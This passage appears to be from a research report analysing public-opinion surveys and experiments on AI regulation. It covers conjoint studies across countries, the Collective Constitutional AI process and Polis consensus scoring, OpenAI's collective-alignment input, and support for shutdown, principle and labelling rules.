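The survey presented as many arguments for testing as against it, but the two sets were not necessarily equally forceful. One argument for testing described software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, causing some to lose their homes. Another described insurers' programs that wrongly denied medical cover to hundreds of thousands of people. Nearly half of respondents found each of these very convincing (47% and 45%). The five arguments against testing were about innovation, costs, market incentives and bureaucracy, and none described a real person or product that regulation had harmed. At most 25% of respondents found any one of them very convincing.

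The domestic part of the survey left out the argument that regulation would stop the United States from dominating AI globally. Reviewers may still have been right that the arguments it included were the strongest opponents were making. The White House had raised the missing objection, and the Program for Public Consultation's press release for the survey, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with it. But the researchers had carried the domestic arguments over from 2024 almost unchanged, and none of them mentions foreign rivals. The omission probably didn't decide the outcome, since 69% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose safety review after reading about foreign competition, but it could have made the majority look larger than it would be in the current debate.

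The briefing may also have helped the case for testing. Before any argument, respondents read that the tests would resemble those for new drugs, and the first supporting argument repeated the comparison. Respondents had seen it several times before the first opposing argument rejected it. The order of the arguments was more even-handed. As printed, each series about a civilian proposal opens with an argument for it and closes with one against it.

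The Program for Public Consultation addresses the concern that a survey might leave out an important argument by having both sides review the text. It also publishes the full text and invites members of the public to take its simulations, so critics can point to a missing argument. To measure the effect of that argument, the researchers would have to show it to a random half of the sample. They randomly divided the 2024 sample into thirds, but did so to give each group a different set of proposals.

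### Five approvals and no order

As in the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents could approve every proposal, so the results don't show which one they would put first. The average respondent backed 3.9 of the five. According to the briefings, some of the rules complement each other, since audits would catch programs that were already in use or had changed since their tests, and disclosure would help both testers and auditors.

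The acceptability scale separates the proposals a little better. Seventy-four per cent of respondents scored labels and the campaign rule above 5, compared with 70% for testing and audits and 65% for disclosure. But the programme reports only whether scores were below, at or above 5, so readers can't tell a 6 from a 10.

The same researchers have tools for measuring priorities. In some simulations, respondents write a budget and immediately see how each choice affects the deficit. A University of Virginia account of the related Citizen Cabinet project describes menus of options and exercises that require trade-offs. In a version about AI, respondents could divide a fixed number of inspectors among testing new programs, auditing old ones and checking labels.

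## Weighing whole packages of rules: an experiment in seven countries

A law on AI settles several questions at once, so a voter may have to accept parts they dislike to get parts they want. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare whole packages of policy features. The researchers vary the features at random, which lets them estimate how much each one affects choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report such an experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata questioned them in December 2025. Respondents cared much more about whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation than about who wrote the rules or whether they were international.

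### How the choices worked

Each package had three features with two versions each, which makes eight possible packages. Respondents saw pairs like this one:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Authority: rules developed by | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level: rules apply at the | national level | international level |

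Each person judged nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

Someone who picks Proposal 1 here might do so because it aims at safety, comes from government or is national, and a single answer can't show which. But over thousands of pairs, packages aimed at safety came from governments as often as from firms, and were national as often as international. If people chose the safety packages more often than others, the aim must be the reason.

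Lundgren and Tallberg measure this with the marginal mean, the average share of times respondents choose a package when it contains a given feature:

$$MM_l = E[Y \mid X_k = l]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the respondent chooses the package and 0 if not, $X_k$ is the package's version of feature $k$, and $l$ is one version, such as "safety". Since respondents choose exactly one package from each pair, a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%.

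Like other paired choices, the format avoids agreement bias. Respondents favoured the proposal shown first, choosing it in 56% of pairs, but every feature appeared equally often on each side, so this couldn't give any feature an advantage. About 39% of respondents failed a hard attention check, which told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The results were much the same, if anything slightly clearer, among the 8,631 who passed.

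### A wide lead for safety

The marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of roughly 12 points. Respondents preferred governments to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by about three points each. The preference for safety was therefore around four times as large as either of these.

A marginal mean of 56% understates how often safety won when it was actually in dispute. The software never showed two identical packages, but in three-sevenths of the pairs both packages had the same aim. In those pairs, a safety package's chance of winning against another safety package averages exactly 50%. If $p$ is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

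$$0.563 = \tfrac{3}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{7}\,p$$

which gives a $p$ of about 61%. The same calculation gives governments and international rules between 52% and 53% each. These are real differences in a sample of this size, but they are small.

To compare whole packages, Lundgren and Tallberg assume that the effects add up, so switching from innovation to safety adds the same number of points whoever writes the rules and wherever they apply. On that assumption, respondents would choose the most popular package (safety, government, international) about 59% of the time and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 41%. Even the least popular safety package, with national rules written by firms, would be chosen 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the most popular innovation package.

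These are success rates against a mix of other packages. If the effects also add up within each pair, about 66% of people would choose the best-liked package in a direct contest with the least-liked, and about 34% would choose the least-liked, which consists of innovation-led national rules written by the industry.

The evidence mostly supports the assumption. In the simpler of two tests, combining safety with government gained an extra 1.3 points at most, which could be due to chance. An interaction of that size would change the estimate for any one package by less than half a point. In a more complicated model, the extra gain was statistically significant but also small.

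The ratings differed much less between packages. The averages imply a score of about 4.8 out of 7 for the best-liked package and 4.5 for the least-liked, both above the midpoint of 4. So respondents had a clear order of preference but would on average accept any of the eight. Every package contained rules, so people who think innovation needs less regulation had no good way to choose less of it.

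The lead for governments is more fragile than its small margin of error suggests. Compared with the first set of questions a respondent saw, the lead was about four points larger in the second set and about three points larger in the third. Since it averaged about three points over all three sets, it must have been close to half a point in the first. Respondents may have formed a view about governments and firms while taking the survey, or learned to pay attention to that line. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order of the sets.

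### Workplace, policing and warfare

The table gives the gaps between marginal means in percentage points. A positive number favours safety, government or international rules.

| Area | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Safety led by a similar amount in all three areas, and the slightly larger gap for warfare could be due to chance. Respondents preferred governments to firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, perhaps because employers and software companies already make most of the decisions there.

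Preferences for civilian and military AI differ most clearly on the level of the rules. International rules led by five points for warfare and by about two for the civilian areas. Similarly, in the American poll from July 2023, more people wanted international rules for military AI than for AI in general. Even for warfare, the preference is mild. A five-point lead means that respondents chose the package with international rules in about 54% of the pairs in which the level differed.

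Similar numbers for safety may reflect different ideas of what safety meant. Before each set of pairs, respondents read a short account of the benefits and dangers of AI in that area. The workplace text mentioned only lost jobs and disrupted labour markets as dangers. The policing text mentioned bias, excessive policing and privacy, and the warfare text mentioned human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war. "People's safety against AI harms" could therefore have meant job protection in one set and limits on attack drones in another. None of the texts described the most capable general-purpose systems or a loss of human control, so the 12-point gap is only indirect evidence about rules for advanced AI.

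The similar results could also mean that people apply one general attitude to AI in every setting. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found some support for this in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much humans controlled them. The best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how willing they were to use military force.

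Still, support depended on the particular use. It fell as humans gave up control, and was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force. Lundgren and Tallberg's text on warfare focused on systems that identify and attack targets, some with little or no human oversight. If it had described software that schedules army supplies, the results might have been closer to those for the workplace.

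### China, the United States and the rest

The seven-country average conceals large differences. In this table, a negative number favours firms or national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
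| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Five of these gaps could be due to chance: safety in China and India, authority in India and South Africa, and level in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg's statement that people in all seven countries put safety first is therefore a little too strong. Without weighting, the preference for safety is statistically clear in China and India too, but the weights correct for groups that are underrepresented in the samples. Only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so some of those respondents counted as much as 17 people. By the usual formula for the effect of weighting, India's 2,060 respondents are about as informative as a random sample of 300.

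The average also gives each country equal weight. If countries were weighted by population, China and India would dominate, and safety's overall lead would fall from about 12 points to about five. The equal-weight average is reasonable to report, but it doesn't measure the opinion of the seven countries' combined population.

Chinese respondents cared most about who writes the rules. They preferred governments to firms by more than ten points, the largest such gap in the seven countries, and were the only ones who clearly preferred national rules. Their two favourite packages both had national rules made by government, with support at about 58% when the aim was safety and 57% when it was innovation. In a separate question, they agreed more strongly than respondents in any other country that AI requires regulation.

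Americans resembled Germans and Britons on safety, but had no preference about the level at which rules are set. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the lack of enthusiasm for international rules in both China and the United States. In parallel surveys, people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Any effective global agreement would need both countries, so respondents may have pictured the rival having a say over their own country's AI.

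A survey by the research organisation RAND doesn't necessarily contradict the American result, though it seems to at first. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among people who picked one of the arrangements on offer, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. But a public-private partnership can be entirely American, so that majority isn't necessarily in favour of international control. Such a partnership also combines government and business, while Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to choose between them.

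Despite these differences, the public in both the United States and China would tend to accept government-made international rules aimed at safety. The estimates imply that this package would win about 60% of its comparisons in the United States and 54% in China. If the same rules were national instead, Americans would like them almost exactly as much, and Chinese respondents would like them more.

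Attitudes to AI explained more of the variation between individuals than political ideology did. People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. Officials and executives who judge public opinion by the people around them could easily underestimate the demand for safety.

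### What an average can hide

A feature can have a positive gap even when most people prefer the alternative. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen because the average combines how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it.

An invented example with five people and two features shows how this happens:

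| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Firms, national | Government, national | Firms, international | Government, international |
| Two people | Government, national | Government, international | Firms, national | Firms, international |

Three of the five people prefer firms to government whenever the level is the same, but they care more about having national rules. The other two care most about having government in charge. If each person compares all six possible pairs, they choose government packages 16 of the 30 times they see one (53%) and firm packages 14 of 30 (47%). Government leads by nearly seven points, although three of the five would rather have firms write the rules.

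That lead is more than twice as large as government's actual lead across the seven countries. Gaps of two or three points, such as those for authority and level, therefore can't show what the majority wants. The effects in the experiment appear to be additive, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the effects in the invented example are perfectly additive too.

Even the wide gap for safety leaves some doubt about whether most people prefer it. With eight packages, someone who ranks every safety package above every innovation package has a personal gap of 57 points, while someone who considers the aim only when the other features are the same has a gap of just 14. If everyone who preferred safety felt as strongly as the first person and everyone who preferred innovation felt as weakly as the second, only about 38% of people would have to prefer safety to produce an average gap of 12.5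 points. If the strong feelings were all on the innovation side instead, about 98% would have to prefer safety. Both cases are far-fetched because strong feelings are unlikely to be all on one side, but the average can't rule them out.

Defenders of conjoint experiments reply that it is useful to combine how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, because elections do the same. Candidates differ in many ways at once, and voters act on the differences they care about most. Nearly everyone might prefer an AI regulator with a free phone line, for instance, but hardly anyone would choose a package of rules for that reason. A measure that counted only preferences would make the phone line look important, while the conjoint average would put its effect near zero. The average also has a clear meaning in an election, as the expected change in a candidate's vote share when one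 feature changes, averaged over the mix of opponents in the experiment. The defenders accept that it doesn't measure the share of people who prefer a feature or a candidate's chance of winning.

This is a good defence if the question is how much a party would gain by promising safety rules. It is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know whether most voters prefer a public regulator to self-regulation, which is how many people would read the result. The experiment also gave all eight packages equal weight, including some that no government is likely to propose, and a different mix could change the size of each effect.

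Lundgren and Tallberg's data could show more directly than most whether a majority prefers safety. Because there are so few packages, about one pair in seven, or roughly 18,300 pairs, should differ only in aim. The share choosing safety in those pairs would show how many people prefer it when the packages are otherwise identical. The published averages combine all the pairs.

### Bans on algorithms and global agreements

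Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, used the same method to study specific dangers instead of general aims. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the authorities should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including their effects on jobs, privacy and discrimination.

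Jobs mattered in every country. A high risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs raised the chance of prohibition by 15 points in Germany, 11 in the United Kingdom and Chile, and seven in China. Creating new jobs lowered it by seven to 14 points. The effects of ethical concerns varied more between countries. Collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 22 points in Germany, 14 in the United Kingdom, and eight or nine in India and China. It had no clear effect in Chile. Discrimination added 17 points in Germany and had no clear effect in China or India.

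In the later experiment, the preference for safety was also strongest in Germany and the United Kingdom and weakest in China and India, so the two studies support each other on this point. Ehret's samples were small, came from opt-in panels and were collected before chatbots became common. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so the results don't show how many people want bans.

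Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, took international rules as given and asked what kind people would prefer. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposed agreements varied in four ways:

- **Members:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries.
- **Lead author:** the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together.
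- **Enforcement:** none, by each country at home, by a group of countries, or global.
- **Subject:** user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general.

Respondents liked broad membership most, but they also preferred rules written by the United Nations and wanted some form of enforcement. They could not choose a national law instead, so these answers don't conflict with the lack of enthusiasm for international rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found in China and the United States. A Chinese respondent may prefer national rules and still think an agreement among 160 countries is better than one among 40.

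The most surprising result is that agreements protecting user data won more support than agreements about autonomous weapons or job losses, even though those two came up most often when people ranked their worries about AI. Gallego and colleagues can't yet explain this, but suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better. If so, pollsters can't infer which rule people want most from which danger they fear most, since a respondent might dread autonomous weapons but doubt that any treaty would stop them.

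### Adding an off switch

None of the packages in these three experiments guaranteed that people could switch off a system already in use, although Ehret's respondents could prohibit an algorithm and Gallego's could choose an enforceable agreement.

Adding a shutdown requirement to Lundgren and Tallberg's design would be fairly easy. A fourth feature could have three versions: no shutdown requirement, a requirement that the company be able to stop the system, and a requirement that it also stop the system when a public authority orders it to. That would make 24 packages. The wording should specify what stops, such as every copy the company runs.

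The experiment should also include a drawback, since the polls that found large majorities for an off switch mentioned none. A fifth feature could be the expected interruption to services that respondents use: none, one hour a year or one day a year. Researchers would have to vary it independently of the switch, so some packages would have interruptions but no switch. They could make those packages believable by attributing the interruptions to safety checks in general.

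The effects would then be on the same scale. If, hypothetically, a company-run switch raised a package's share by nine points and a day's interruption lowered it by six, the switch would outweigh the interruption for the average respondent, but it would not if the interruption lowered the share by 12 points. With the same number of people and pairs as in the seven-country experiment, the margin of error on the difference between two versions of the switch would be a little over one point overall and just under two points in the United States.

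Researchers could add a fixed principle, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, and a warning rule, such as a duty to report dangerous test results. They could then compare shutdown, principles and warnings directly, but each package would have seven lines. Dropping the national or international level would shorten the list. To avoid the problem that Abramson and colleagues identified, every respondent should also see two packages that are identical except for the switch, and say whether they support each one.

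## Letting the public write the principles: Collective Constitutional AI

In most of the surveys described so far, researchers wrote the rules and the public judged them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as the first language model trained on principles that members of the public chose together.

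The project builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, or constitution. For each of many prompts, a grading model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices train another model to score answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well.

### Proposing and voting

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read about it in the past four months. The organisers added this filter because people in pilot tests had submitted off-topic or meaningless statements. It probably made the participants more interested in AI than most people. Huang and colleagues assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by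 March 2023, but having heard of a product is a much easier requirement to meet.

They used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements. Nobody can reply to a statement, and unlike the respondents in the Maryland survey, the participants read no arguments for and against. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement.)

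Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a chatbot's principles could not control. For example, they removed a proposal to restrict AI use by people with criminal records. The exercise therefore covered fixed behavioural principles and cannot show how people would rank an off switch or pre-release review.

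The organisers started the vote with 21 "seed" statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have affected the result much, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 are in the final constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the results, gives a principle on human rights and equal treatment as an example of agreement between the public and the company. The principle's wording is almost identical to a seed statement. Participants endorsed it, but this doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

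### How Polis scores consensus

The software looks for statements that people who usually disagree can both accept. It works in four steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into clusters, called opinion groups, using only their votes and ignoring what the statements mean.
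4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that would agree, then multiplies these shares together.

The score for a statement is

$$\text{score} = \prod_g \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2}$$

where $a_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with it and $n_g$ is the number who voted on it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the organisation behind Polis, explains the added 1 and 2. They set the estimate at one-half when nobody has voted, and they stop a few early votes from counting for too much. If two people vote and both agree, the estimate is 75% instead of 100%.

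In this invented example, the statement with more support overall gets the lower score:

| Statement | Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should never refuse a lawful request | 197 of 198 | 24 of 48 | 90% | 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.50 |
| AI should say when it is unsure | 171 of 198 | 42 of 48 | 87% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The larger group's share of agreement with the first statement is (197 + 1) / (198 + 2) = 0.99. An ordinary vote would put that statement first, but Polis ranks it lower because half of the smaller group did not agree, and each group's share counts equally whatever its size.

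The software found two opinion groups among the participants. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. A statement could pass with 85% agreement in both groups, or with 72% in one if the other was unanimous. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the company's, not because they considered that level of support sufficient.

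Many statements near the cut-off could have passed or failed by chance. Even if all the votes had been on the 275 surviving statements, each would have had only about 139 votes. With those votes divided between the groups in proportion to their size, a score of 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 0.1. The median score was well within 0.1 of the cut-off.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 85% of each group agrees, the score is 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four. A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike often enough to form a group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is too strong for the two groups Polis identified, since either could block a principle, but it is a fair worry for smaller minorities spread across them.

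### What people agreed on

The final constitution lists 75 principles without scores, so it doesn't rank them. The statements that the researchers merged give some idea of what participants cared about. Twelve were about honesty and accuracy, ten about objectivity, and nine about keeping AI in the service of humans, such as "AI should never control humans".

Two statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial. Others had little support overall, including proposals that AI should have emotions, should not give advice, should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, and should be an ordained minister.

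About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides and access for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behaviour to encourage, while the company's more often described bad behaviour to avoid.

The lists also differ on human control. About a quarter of the company's 58 principles concern threats to humanity or an AI's own desires, power and identity. The public list has only a few such principles, and none mentions obedience or self-preservation. This difference doesn't prove the public cared less about control, because the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public list but not in the company's.

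The researchers had to reword the statements to use them in training. They turned several statements against AI ruling people into "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." Participants had voted for an absolute rule, but the reworded version is a comparison, so the grading model has to choose one of two responses even if both break the rule.

### What changed in the model

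The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into scores, as in chess. The 22-point lead in harmlessness means people would prefer the company's version in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

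The clearest change was in bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, though Anthropic calls the overall difference small. Another test compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with Americans' answers. Although the public chose its principles, the public model's answers were two to three points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

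Some answers followed the public constitution closely. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. The public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. This answer fits a principle on learning from mistakes, but it is misleading because the model doesn't learn from its conversations, and so it conflicts with the constitution's call for truthfulness.

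These examples are suggestive, but the researchers had no measure of how well the model followed each principle. They also used the same training prompts for both models, so a principle irrelevant to those prompts may have had little effect. Other technical choices also affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for inappropriate responses, until the researchers, without public input, gave less weight to the harmlessness data.

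### OpenAI asks for reactions to answers

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a random ranking would score 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

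OpenAI adopted only some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from the AI software provider LLMBase, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants had supported allowing both.

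OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the public on political content, since someone who judges a single answer can't see what would happen if a campaign generated millions of personalised messages. But this also means that the public's role was only advisory. Participants in the 2023 exercise had more control over the text but less over any product, because their constitution shaped an experimental model while Claude continued to use Anthropic's.

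OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an earlier process whose organisers did measure support for the final text. More than 1,500 people took part over two weeks, at a cost of about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% supported the resulting guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group measured, including each political party group.

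More recent projects vary widely in size. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* describes a March 2026 exercise in which 62 people cast 671 votes on 20 statements about AI in care, government and everyday life. The leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive of three groups. Statements averaged about 34 votes each, so that 88% could be seven people out of eight.

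Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with preferences from 15,000 people in five countries, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can train models directly on preferences like these, but the preferences don't give the public a written rule to read and debate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public's ability to read and debate the rules as one of the main advantages of a constitution.

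### Popular but vague

Some of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) offer very little guidance. They favour the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", or that has "the most good qualities". How the grading model interprets these words depends on earlier training that the participants did not control.

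Polis may favour vague principles, because a specific statement gives people more to disagree with. Everyone can support "good qualities" while imagining different ones. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that the platform produces "illusions of consensus" by having people vote on statements out of context. Connor reports that a Dutch civic association abandoned Polis after one trial because its members saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had grouped as a consensus. That criticism is less damaging here, since a constitution can reasonably cover unrelated subjects, but the participants never had to discuss what they meant.

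People can disagree about what a clear-sounding principle means. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) analysed people's open-ended comments on chatbots and found conflicting definitions of truthfulness. The public constitution has a similar tension. One principle favours information that "reflects all sides of a situation", and another favours facts over opinion. A model asked about a conspiracy theory may have to choose between them.

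Principles written by companies can also conflict or be open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that in Anthropic's earlier constitution, a principle about reducing long-term risk to humanity could conflict with one about respecting privacy and independence. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that where principles in OpenAI's Model Spec contradicted each other or needed subjective interpretation, OpenAI's models gave different answers and often broke the spec.

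A vague principle can still be useful in training. *C3AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, although specific principles gave finer control. Enforcement requires a more precise rule, because an outside inspector must be able to tell when a company has broken it. For example, an inspector could check whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, but could hardly prove that it failed to choose the "most worthwhile" answer.

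Adding detail to rules leaves fewer decisions ambiguous. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested this on 37,286 moderation decisions from a Reddit forum, with an AI model as the auditor. When the auditor saw only the titles of the rules, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text. The forum's rules are narrower than a chatbot's constitution, so the same amount of detail might help a constitution less. More detail would also give voters more to disagree about, and a statement that passed as a title might fail as a full rule.

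OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that telling a model to be honest doesn't settle what it should do in every case. The Model Spec therefore separates hard rules from defaults that users can override, and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers in borderline cases. OpenAI has also published a set of tests to check whether its models comply. These measures make the rules easier to enforce, but whoever picks the examples decides much of what each principle means. The public could help decide that meaning by judging specific cases, as Huang and colleagues suggest and OpenAI's participants did.

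### Reasons and firm rules

Anthropic has mostly moved away from lists of principles. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, generally favours "good values and judgment" over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it keeps. A company spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. The idea is that a model that understands the reason for a principle can apply it to cases nobody foresaw.

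This doesn't remove the vagueness, because judgment can vary too. But Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that the document often gives concrete help with interpretation, including definitions, examples and an order of priorities. The constitution also keeps some firm rules, which set absolute limits, unlike the comparisons used to train the 2023 models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions a ban on helping with biological weapons, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

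A constitution made of reasons is harder to write by public vote than one made of firm rules. Polis limits statements to 140 characters, according to Connor, and two people can support the same rule for opposite reasons. Even with firm rules, voters would still need to see difficult cases, such as a vaccine researcher who asks about a dangerous virus.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution, so that they could see how a model applied their principles and correct the wording. In a computer simulation, the process still worked when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, assuming that 75% of the deliberating body's members meant well. Organisers of a real process would have to find a way to select such a body.

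## Where shutdown, fixed principles and warnings stand across the surveys

Only one of the six exercises made people choose between a fixed principle, a shutdown mechanism and a warning. In the pairings run by the Future of Life Institute, voters chose the ban on self-replicating AI 61% of the time, prompt shutdown 60% and labels on AI-made content 54%. Even this order is uncertain, because the institute doesn't state how many pairs each voter judged. Allowing for weighting, each would have had to judge about twenty for the six-point gap between shutdown and labels to be distinguishable from chance.

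Any wider comparison has to use surveys with different questions. Each rank in the table below is a rule's place among comparable items in the same survey. In rows marked "rating; pairings", the same respondents answered in both formats.

| Type | Wording, shortened | Survey | Format | Support | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree | 86% | 1st of 3 |
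| Shutdown | Human control with an off switch, or more independent AI | Future of Life Institute | Opposing statements | 77% | 2nd of 6 |
| Shutdown | Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | Future of Life Institute | Rating; pairings | 83%; 60% | Joint 2nd; joint 7th of 33 |
| Fixed principle | No self-replication or resistance to shutdown | Future of Life Institute | Rating; pairings | 76%; 61% | Joint 10th; 6th of 33 |
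| Fixed principle | 75 principles for a chatbot | Huang and colleagues | Votes on statements | Score of 0.72 or more | Unranked |
| Warning | Labels on AI-made content | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* | Rating | 91% | 1st of 18 |
| Warning | Labels on deepfakes | Program for Public Consultation | Favour or oppose, after arguments | 80% | Joint 1st of 5 |
| Warning | Labels on content that could pass for human work | Future of Life Institute | Rating; pairings | 77%; 54% | Joint 6th; joint 10th of 33 |
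| Review | Required instead of voluntary review | AI Policy Institute | Paired choice | 65% | Joint 5th of 8 |
| Review | Tests before general use | Program for Public Consultation | Favour or oppose, after arguments | 79% | 3rd of 5 |
| Review | Independent review of highly autonomous AI | Future of Life Institute | Rating; pairings | 77%; 51% | Joint 6th; joint 14th of 33 |
| Ban | Temporary ban, against no regulation; against standards | AI Policy Institute | Paired choices | 63%; 21% | 2nd of 3 |
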